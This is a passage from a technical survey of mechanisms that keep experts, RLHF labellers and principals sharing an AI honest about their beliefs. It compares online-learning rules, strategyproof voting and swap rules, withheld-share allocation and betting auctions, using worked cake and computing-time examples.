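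If experts are honest, a learner that always backs the side with more weight can keep its loss to about twice that of the best expert over a long run. With selfish experts and the standard rule, it can lose four times as much as the best expert. Suppose two experts always claim certainty in opposite directions and the learner picks the wrong side in every one of $T$ rounds. One of the experts is wrong in at most half of the rounds. If her actual belief in those rounds was close to 50%, her loss measured by that belief was only about half a point each time. If she was rightly certain in the other rounds, her total loss by this measure is at most about $T/4$, while the learner's is $T$.

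Roughgarden and Schrijvers reduce the factor of four to at most $2+\sqrt2$, or about 3.4, with a rule that keeps experts honest. If the learner may choose at random, the best rule they find has a factor of 2.62, whereas a factor of one is possible with honest experts. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no algorithm of this type can bring average regret to zero for absolute loss when experts are selfish. If the learner uses squared error instead, the standard algorithm keeps these experts honest.

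### When only relative weight matters

Freeman and colleagues object that experts care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight would change nobody's influence. Principals, too, care about their share. When experts care about their share, even the standard algorithm with squared error can reward lying.

In their example, one expert thinks an event is 50% likely and the others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so each unit of her weight becomes a larger share of the total. She therefore gains by reporting more than 50%. With a learning rate of one third, their formula implies that her best report is about 52.5% against two rivals and close to 60% against a very large number of rivals.

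Alice did the reverse when she believed A was 37% likely, because Critch's rule left her rivals with no weight after B. In the example from Freeman and colleagues, the rivals lose only a third of their weight, so the expert can still gain from having more weight herself.

Valsecchi describes a 1989 paper by Bayarri and DeGroot in which experts report probabilities and want their future reports to get more weight relative to those of other experts. They found that an expert with almost no weight claims certainty about one outcome, while an expert with almost all the weight never makes a dramatic report. An expert may also give zero probability to an outcome she thinks possible if she expects that the others will have predicted it well when it happens.

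Bayarri and DeGroot proved that honesty is always best for only one smooth utility function, the logarithm of the ratio of an expert's weight to everyone else's combined weight. This explains why Alice, whose utility was the logarithm of her share, was honest as a junior partner but not as an equal one. The logarithm of her share is almost the same as the logarithm of the ratio only while her share is small. If her utility were the logarithm of the ratio, she would care as much about cutting Bob's share from 2% to 1% as about raising her own from 1% to 2%.

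#### Learning rules that keep experts honest

Freeman and colleagues designed a rule, Weighted-Score Update (WSU), that keeps experts honest even if they care about their share. It changes each expert's share $\pi_i$ to

$$\pi_i\Big(1-\eta\big(\ell_i-\sum_j\pi_j\ell_j\big)\Big),$$

where $\sum_j\pi_j\ell_j$ is the average loss of all the experts, weighted by their shares. Experts who did better than average gain exactly what the others lose, so the shares still add up to one without rescaling. An expert's new share falls in proportion to their own loss, and with a proper loss function the honest report keeps that loss lowest on average.

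With $K$ experts and $T$ rounds, the regret of WSU is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$. The researchers tested it on forecasts from FiveThirtyEight's American football contest, choosing groups at random from the 302 people who predicted all 267 games of the 2018–19 season. For ten experts, the bound is about 50 over the season, which is a weak guarantee. WSU did about as well as the standard multiplicative-weights algorithm in the test, but Hedge beat both. Every algorithm received the same reports, so the test measured how much accuracy is lost by using an honest rule, not whether forecasters lie under the others.

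WSU assumes that experts think only about the next round. If they look further ahead, they can gain from small lies. Frongillo and colleagues found that some standard algorithms come close to preventing this. Their learner uses regularisation, a penalty that stops small changes in the reports from having large effects on its choice. Any report that is too far from an expert's true belief is then worse for that expert than some other report, whatever the other experts do. This holds no matter how the expert values being chosen in later rounds.

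*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first rule that makes such experts exactly honest while average regret shrinks to zero. In every round, its algorithm, FPL-ELF, holds a fresh set of lotteries, one for each past event. Each lottery picks an expert at random and may give that expert a penalty point, which is more likely if the expert's forecast of that event was worse. The learner then follows the expert with the fewest points.

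| Learning rule | What the experts care about | Honest? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard multiplicative weights | Share in the next round | Not always | Order of $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, compared with reports |
| WSU | Share in the next round | Yes | At most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ |
| Regularised learning | Chance of being chosen in any later round | Nearly | Order of $\sqrt T$ |
| FPL-ELF | Chance of being chosen in any later round | Yes | Order of $\sqrt{TK}\,\log T$ |

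Exact honesty weakens the performance guarantee more as the number of experts, $K$, grows. With 100 experts, $\sqrt K$ is 10, while $\sqrt{\ln K}$ is about 2.1. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every exactly honest rule has this drawback, but they haven't proved it. They also assume that experts treat the rounds as independent, so the guarantee doesn't cover principals who expect early observations to help predict later ones.

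Regret is higher if the learner can consult only one expert in each round. For this case, Freeman and colleagues give a version of WSU whose regret grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that this version can't do better in the worst case. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) considers learners that choose several experts at once, using algorithms that add random noise before choosing. It finds that some kinds of noise keep experts approximately honest, but Gaussian noise does not. These limits matter less for a shared AI because it normally has every principal's report.

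The experts in all these models want to be chosen or given weight and don't care what the learner does next, whereas a principal wants priority because of what the AI will do with it. In the cake example, extra priority helped Alice only if it took her across a threshold. A rule that rewards honesty with a larger expected share of priority would not make her honest if lying were more likely to take her across that threshold. The regret bounds also protect the learner's forecasts, whereas a lie told to a shared AI mainly harms the other principals.

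### Labellers who train a language model

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In their version, each labeller states the probability that one answer is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average. Hao and Duan assume that the developer later finds out from customers which answer really was better. The system then multiplies each labeller's weight by

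$$1-\alpha\times(\text{average squared error}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that depends on how many labellers and rounds there are.

They prove that labellers who want the largest total weight over time will be honest, and that regret grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$. If the system always gives all labellers equal weight or uses the median report, regret can grow in proportion to $T$. The median also doesn't keep labellers honest in this model, because each wants the system to use their report, and in equilibrium they all report the same arbitrary number.

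Hao and Duan's penalties are far milder than Critch's. For five labellers and 100 rounds, their formula sets $\alpha$ at about 0.12. A labeller who was certain and wrong about every pair of answers in a round would lose 12% of their weight, and one who always said 50% would lose 3%. Under Critch's rule, a principal who was certain and wrong even once would lose all their weight.

The proof that labellers will report honestly depends on them caring about their own weight rather than their share of the total weight. But Hao and Duan use these shares to combine the reports, so a labeller who wanted influence should care about their share too. When there is one pair of answers per round, the update is the same as the standard algorithm with squared error, which Freeman and colleagues showed can reward lying by experts who care about their share.

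Their model also leaves out a motive that they mention. A user can pull the current average towards their own view by giving an extreme rating of 0 or 10. In the last round, when future weight no longer matters, the rule would not discourage a labeller from doing this.

A labeller's preference for one answer may express a taste as much as a prediction, and the system treats customers' experience as the correct answer. A labeller with unusual tastes could therefore be given less weight without being wrong about any fact. By contrast, Critch's rule adjusts principals' weights only according to their predictions of what the AI will observe, however unusual their wishes are.

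Hao and Duan tested their rule on summarising Reddit posts. They generated the labellers' preferences and the correct answers at random, and in a run with five labellers the weights came to reflect accuracy. Because the labellers were simulated, the test can't show whether people, or language models doing the same job, would misreport to increase their weight. The 2025 theorem by Komiyama and colleagues doesn't answer this question either, because they assume that experts want to be chosen and work out what those experts should report.

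## Rules meant to make honest reporting pay

A rule that keeps principals honest must ensure that honest reporting gets them more of what they want, such as cake or computing time, whereas a rule for experts who only want weight can reward them with weight alone. Economists have found several rules that keep principals honest, but all of them have drawbacks.

### Giving control of each event to one principal

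Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, ask which rules are strategyproof when people can misreport both their beliefs and their tastes. They add one mild condition, unanimity: if everyone has the same favourite plan, the rule must choose it. With three or more possible outcomes, they prove that such a rule must give some principal their favourite outcome in every event. Reported beliefs can affect only who that principal is, and only in two ways:

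- One principal picks the event she thinks likeliest from a fixed menu, and a second principal controls what happens otherwise.
- Two principals each start with control of one event, and they swap if each thinks the other's event is likelier. Bahel and Sprumont call this a consensual rule.

A rule can also assign some events without using beliefs at all, and it can treat separate groups of events in different ways.

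The swap rule works well for the cake. Suppose Alice starts out controlling green and Bob red, and whoever controls the colour that appears gets the whole cake. Alice reports that red is more likely and Bob reports that green is, so they swap. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 3 before the swap. Critch's rule arranged the same bet when both were honest, but under the swap rule neither can gain by lying. A report counts only as a yes or no to the swap, so reporting 51% has the same effect as reporting 90%.

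Ignoring the strength of people's beliefs can leave everyone worse off by their own estimates. Suppose Alice thinks red is 60% likely and Bob thinks green is 55% likely. They still swap, so Alice expects 0.6 × 30 = 18 and Bob expects 0.55 × 30 = 16.5. Both would prefer to split the cake and get 20 each, but the rule can never produce a split because half a cake is nobody's favourite outcome.

Bahel and Sprumont give a starker example. A city council is deciding where to build an airport, and two councillors each value their favourite site at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise site at 0.99. No strategyproof and unanimous rule can choose the compromise. A rule that did would also have to choose it when the councillors liked it only slightly more than their worst sites, and one of them could then gain by lying. Dictatorship is therefore the only strategyproof rule whose choices are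 always Pareto-optimal.

#### More principals and more events

Because a principal may have allies, the outcome in any one event can depend on the preferences of at most two principals, however many there are. Bahel and Sprumont imagine three councillors choosing a site, with control of the choice depending on a three-horse race. The first councillor gets control if the horse she calls most likely to win does win. Otherwise, a fixed rotation determines which of her two colleagues gets it. She gives the horses chances of 52%, 12% and 36%. She likes the same site as the second councillor, and the third councillor's favourite is the one she likes least.

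If she is honest, she controls the first event and her ally controls the second, so she has a 64% chance of getting her favourite site. If she claims that the third horse is most likely to win, she controls the third event and her ally controls the first, which raises her chance to 88%.

If every event makes different outcomes available, a rule that rewards honest reporting can't let beliefs affect who controls an event at all. A principal whose favourite option exists only when it rains would exaggerate the chance of rain to get control of that event. The cake example avoids this problem because the cake's colour doesn't affect how the robot can divide it.

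With two principals, the share that a strategyproof rule can guarantee also shrinks as the number of events grows. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) describes a 2017 result by Amanatidis and co-authors about dividing indivisible goods between two people. Applied to events, suppose each principal sorts ten events into two piles, as evenly as possible by their own beliefs. A non-random strategyproof rule that gives each event to one principal can guarantee both of them at most a fifth of the value they place on their own worse pile.

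The average loss can be much smaller. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (2026) studies rules with the same two components, where people either pick a bundle or exchange bundles if both want to. Its figures imply that no such rule gets more than about 85% of the highest expected total in the hardest case the paper constructs.

#### Treating every principal alike

The picking and swapping rules assign roles to particular people, which rival governments might refuse to accept. *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences* (Bahel, 2024) studies anonymous rules, under which nothing depends on who submitted which report. No anonymous rule is both strategyproof and unanimous, so Bahel weakens unanimity to apply only to outcomes the rule sometimes chooses. He proves that every rule meeting these conditions either fixes the outcome of an event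 in advance or chooses between only two outcomes for it.

In his example, ten friends are choosing between the beach and an amusement park for a reunion. If at least seven prefer the beach, they go there whether it is sunny or cloudy, and if at most three do, they go to the park. If four to six do, everyone votes on whether to go to the beach if it is cloudy and the park if it is sunny, or the other way round. The first plan needs six votes.

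For Alice and Bob, the swap rule fits this description. The two outcomes are "Alice gets the cake" and "Bob gets the cake". Since they disagree about which is better, they vote on which colour goes with which outcome, and the default stands unless both want to change it. They therefore lose nothing from anonymity here, but they still can't get a split.

### Voting on a particular bet

Alice and Bob can do better than the swap rule because the AI already knows their utilities. Bahel and Sprumont point out that limiting the preferences people might have can allow more strategyproof rules. They also note that a vote between two plans chosen in advance is always strategyproof.

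Suppose the robot splits the cake unless both people prefer a bet that gives Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green. A person who is more than 2/3 sure of their colour expects more than 20 from the bet, so the robot counts such a report as a vote for it. When both are 90% sure, they bet and expect 27 each. When Alice is 60% sure and Bob 55%, they split the cake and get 20 each. The robot can also offer the reverse bet. Whatever Bob reports, Alice then has a choice between the split and at most one bet, and an honest report gets her whichever she prefers.

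The vote can still miss an improvement. If Alice is 75% sure of red and Bob is 60% sure of green, Bob votes against the bet and they split the cake. Suppose the robot instead gave Alice the whole cake on red with a chance of 70%, split it on red otherwise, and gave Bob all of it on green. By their own beliefs, they would expect

$$\text{Alice: } 0.75\,(0.7\times30+0.3\times20)=20.25,\qquad \text{Bob: } 0.4\times0.3\times20+0.6\times30=20.4.$$

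Both numbers are higher than 20. The robot can't just search the reports for an improvement like this, because people would then have a reason to shape their reports to get a better one. *Truthful Fair Division* (2010) shows that no rule without randomness can be truthful and also give everyone more than an equal share whenever that is possible. Its solution is to draw a division at random, without looking at the reports, and use it only if everyone's report implies that it beats an equal share. Honest people then never expect less than an equal share, and they expect more if the draw could produce a better division.

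The same vote works for the equal partners who divide a day of computing time. Suppose the AI proposes that each partner get 75% of the day if the colour they expect comes up and 25% if the other does. With logarithmic utility, anyone who is more than 63% sure of their colour prefers this to an even split. Partners who are 90% sure accept it, and their certainty equivalents are 0.672, the same as in the equilibrium where both misreport. Shares of 90% and 10% would have given them 0.722, but the AI has to choose its proposal before it knows what they believe.

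### Withholding part of each share

*Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) presents a rule that doesn't require this guess. It is meant for cases such as teams in an internet company competing for computing resources they don't pay for. The rule, called the Partial Allocation mechanism, starts with the division that maximises the weighted sum of the logarithms of everyone's reported values. For the two partners, this is the division that Critch's rule would produce. The mechanism then gives each person only a fraction of their share and discards the rest.

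The fraction depends on how much a person's presence costs the others. With two principals, Alice keeps

$$f_A=\left(\frac{V_B}{V_B^{\text{alone}}}\right)^{w_B/w_A},$$

where $V_B$ is the value of Bob's share before any reduction, according to his report, and $V_B^{\text{alone}}$ is what he would have if Alice weren't there. The weights are $w_A$ and $w_B$. With more principals, the fraction in the brackets becomes a product with one such factor for each of the others, raised to that person's weight relative to Alice's.

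When the partners are honest and each is 90% sure of the opposite colour, Bob's share is worth 0.722 of a day to him. Without Alice he would have the whole day, so Alice keeps 0.722 of her share. Her certainty equivalent is therefore 0.722 × 0.722, or about 0.52, and Bob's is the same. Under Critch's rule, each would have 0.67 if both misreported. Whatever the colour, the AI leaves 28% of the day unused.

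Alice can't do better by lying. With equal weights, she receives $V_AV_B/V_B^{\text{alone}}$, where $V_A$ is what her full share is really worth to her. Her report doesn't affect the denominator, and the AI chooses the division with the largest product of reported values, so an honest report makes the AI maximise what she will receive. Under Critch's rule, she gained 7% by reporting 63% for red while Bob was honest. The same report here would give her a certainty equivalent of 0.774 × 0.602, or about 0.47.

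The next table compares certainty equivalents for partners with different degrees of confidence in opposite colours. An even split gives each of them 0.5.

| Each one's confidence | Critch's rule, both honest | Critch's rule, both misreport | Vote on shares of 75% and 25% | Part of each share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.510 | 0.508 | 0.500 | 0.260 |
| 75% | 0.570 | 0.553 | 0.570 | 0.325 |
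| 90% | 0.722 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.522 |
| 99% | 0.946 | 0.888 | 0.742 | 0.894 |

Withholding part of each share does better than an even split only if the partners are more than about 89% sure, and better than mutual lying only if they are almost 99% sure. The loss is largest when they agree about the colour, because then each takes half the day from the other and keeps only half of what remains. Each ends up with a quarter of the day, and the AI wastes the other half.

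#### When withholding is worth it

Cole and colleagues prove that two equal participants each keep at least half of their original share, and that with any number of participants each keeps at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of theirs. For two equal partners, the first guarantee is no better than an even split, since half of an original share is at most half the day.

The rule becomes more useful with many principals who expect different things. Suppose ten principals are each certain of a different event. Each gets the whole day if their event happens, and the AI withholds nothing because their claims don't conflict. An even split would give each a tenth of the day.

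The principal with less weight loses a larger fraction of their share. If Alice has 1% of the weight, Bob has 99% and they agree about the colour, she keeps $0.99^{99}$ of her share, or 37%, and he keeps 95% of his, but only about 5% of the day is wasted.

Some loss is unavoidable if principals have linear utility and so care only about their expected share. Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful rule can then guarantee each of two participants more than three quarters of the value of their original share, and that the limit falls towards a half as more participants join. They also give a second rule for such participants that works better when many compete for a few goods. Under this rule, if 21 equal principals spread their demand evenly over two possible observations, each would keep at least 95% of that value.

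If the AI gave Bob the time it withheld from Alice, he would have a reason to distort his report, because that report partly determines how much she loses. The AI could offer the time to outsiders instead.

#### Principals who care only about their expected share

If its principals have linear utility, an AI can sometimes reward honesty without waste. *An Equivalence between Wagering and Fair-Division Mechanisms*, by Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan, shows that dividing goods without money is mathematically equivalent to a kind of betting in which the goods are claims on events, as in the betting pool. A rule for dividing goods can therefore also be used to divide priority among principals.

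The method in Ma and colleagues' paper starts with one such rule. With two principals, each nominates the observation they think is most likely. By default, they split the resource evenly whatever is observed. If their nominations differ, they trade shares so that each gets the whole resource if their own nominated observation occurs and nothing if the other's does. This is a milder version of the swap rule because it falls back on an even split. If Alice thinks red is 60% likely and Bob thinks green is 55% likely, Alice expects to get 60% of the resource and Bob expects to get 55%.

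With $n$ principals, each nominates $n-1$ observations. After an observation, each principal gets $1/n$ of the resource, plus another $1/n$ if they nominated that observation, minus $1/(n(n-1))$ for each other principal who nominated it. A principal's report affects their own gains but not their own losses, so they should nominate the observations they think are most likely.

The rule misses deals that would benefit everyone involved when people nominate the same observation. If Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 60% sure of it, both nominate red and expect half of the resource. They would both prefer that Alice get 70% of the resource on red, and that Bob get the other 30% on red and all of it on green. Alice would then expect 63%, and Bob 58%.

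A smoother version replaces the nominations with scores. *An Equivalence Between Fair Division and Wagering Mechanisms* uses the same link to turn competitive scoring rules, which reward people for predicting better than others, into truthful ways of dividing goods. Suppose each partner's score is one minus the square of the probability they gave to what didn't happen, and Alice gets half the day plus half the difference between the two scores. If each is 90% sure of the opposite colour, Alice's share on red is

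$$0.5+0.5\,(0.99-0.19)=0.9.$$

This is also the share she gets from Critch's rule if both partners have logarithmic utility and are honest. But under the scores, she has reason to be honest only if she cares solely about her expected share. With logarithmic utility, she would again understate her confidence to protect herself on green. She would like the nomination rule even less, because it would leave her with nothing on green.

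### Bets between people with private beliefs

Eliaz and Spiegler (2007), in *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade*, study a different obstacle to honest betting. They consider two people who disagree about the future, don't know each other's priors and can pay each other. One of them will later take an action that affects who wins the bet. A fashion retailer and a supplier betting on demand for the coming season might be in this position.

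Their example has two periods. In the first, neither person knows whether demand will be high or low. In the second, the retailer finds out and places a large or a small order. Nobody else can verify demand, so the two can bet only on the size of the order. Suppose the right order is worth 6 more to the retailer than the wrong one, whether demand is high or low.

Both people value money linearly, so without a limit they would want to bet as much as possible. But if the retailer had to pay 8 more after a large order than after a small one, it would place a small order even when demand was high, giving up 6 to save 8. The order would then reveal nothing about demand, leaving nothing to bet on. Eliaz and Spiegler call a bet efficient if it gives the two people the largest total expected gain, each judging by their own prior, without leading the retailer to place the wrong order. In an efficient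 bet, the retailer's payments after the two orders must therefore differ by exactly 6.

If the supplier thinks high demand is 70% likely and the retailer thinks it is 40% likely, the efficient bet is worth (0.7 − 0.4) × 6 = 1.8 to them in total. If the retailer were more optimistic, the payments would go in the opposite direction, and the limit would be the cost of placing a large order when demand is low, which is also 6 here.

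#### An auction for the bet

Eliaz and Spiegler show that when the two costs are equal, an auction always produces the efficient bet. Each person submits a sealed bid for the right to receive 6 from the other if the retailer places a large order. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and the two split the proceeds equally.

To see how this works, suppose each thinks the other's probability of high demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, each bids 8 times their own probability. To check this, suppose one person believes the probability is $\theta$ but bids as if it were $z$, while the other follows this formula. The first person then wins with probability $z$, and their expected gain is

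$$6\theta(2z-1)-4z^2+2(1-z^2)=12\theta z-6\theta-6z^2+2.$$

The first term on the left comes from the prize, the second from giving the other person half of the winning bid, and the third from receiving half after losing. The total is highest when $z=\theta$. Before the bids are known, everyone expects to gain something, and even a person at 50% expects 0.5.

The supplier therefore bids 5.6 and the retailer 3.2. The supplier wins and, after the proceeds are shared, has paid the retailer 2.8. If the order is large, the retailer gives back 6, for a net loss of 3.2. By their own beliefs, the retailer expects to gain 0.4 and the supplier 1.4, which adds up to the full 1.8. Exaggeration can't make the bet bigger, because the bet's size depends only on the cost of placing the wrong order.

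#### Why equal costs help

The buyer of a claim on high demand wants to understate the probability of high demand to lower the price, and the seller wants to overstate it. If both know in advance who will sell, these opposite lies can prevent some worthwhile trades. If their costs are equal, each might end up buying or selling, so neither knows which lie would help.

Eliaz and Spiegler show that the problem is equivalent to dissolving a business partnership. Two partners own an asset together and want it to go to whoever values it more. The costs of placing the wrong order in each of the two cases correspond to the partners' initial shares. Efficient bets are possible for more distributions of beliefs as these costs become more equal, and for every distribution when they are the same. If a wrong order costs nothing in one of the cases, no mechanism can always produce the efficient bet.

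The result is weaker than strategyproofness. The equilibrium bids depend on how likely each person thinks the other's possible beliefs are, and Eliaz and Spiegler assume that both people agree on these probabilities. They also assume, much as Critch did, that learning the other's belief wouldn't change a person's own.

#### When principals can influence what the AI observes

*Bargaining over bets* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2009) includes a case where both people can affect the outcome they bet on. Two team members agree how to share the profits from a project, then each decides whether to work on it. The project succeeds only if both work. If the agreement gave one of them too much after a failure, that person would choose not to work and the project would fail. The result about equal costs still holds as long as the bet doesn't change anyone's behavior.

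Principals who share an AI could face the same problem. Under the honest bet on the cake, Alice gets 30 units if the cake looks red and nothing if it looks green, so if she could shine a red lamp on a green cake for less than 30 units, she would. The swap rule, the vote and the withheld shares all keep Alice honest about her beliefs, but they don't stop her from using the lamp.

### What each rule gives up

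| Rule | When honesty is best | What the principals give up |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping control of events | Whatever the others report | Every compromise, so the result may not be Pareto-optimal |
| Voting on a bet | Whatever the others report, if the AI knows everyone's utilities | Pareto-optimality, unless the AI proposes a suitable bet |
| Withholding part of each share | Whatever the others report, if a person's value rises in proportion to their share | Part of the resource |
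| Nominating observations | Whatever the others report, if people care only about their expected share | Deals between people who expect the same observation |
| Auctioning the bet | If the other person bids according to the equilibrium | Generality, because it needs money, linear utility and equal costs of manipulation |

The auction and the withheld shares both make principals give something up for what they take from each other. Cole and colleagues compare the discarded resources to payments in an auction, except that nobody receives them. Eliaz and Spiegler's auction returns every payment to the two people, so it wastes nothing. It can do this because honesty has to be each person's best choice only when the other is also following the equilibrium. For principals who don't trust each other enough to assume that, the vote on a bet is the simplest alternative. It can't leave any of them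 worse off, by their own beliefs, than an even split would, and they don't have to guess what the others will report.
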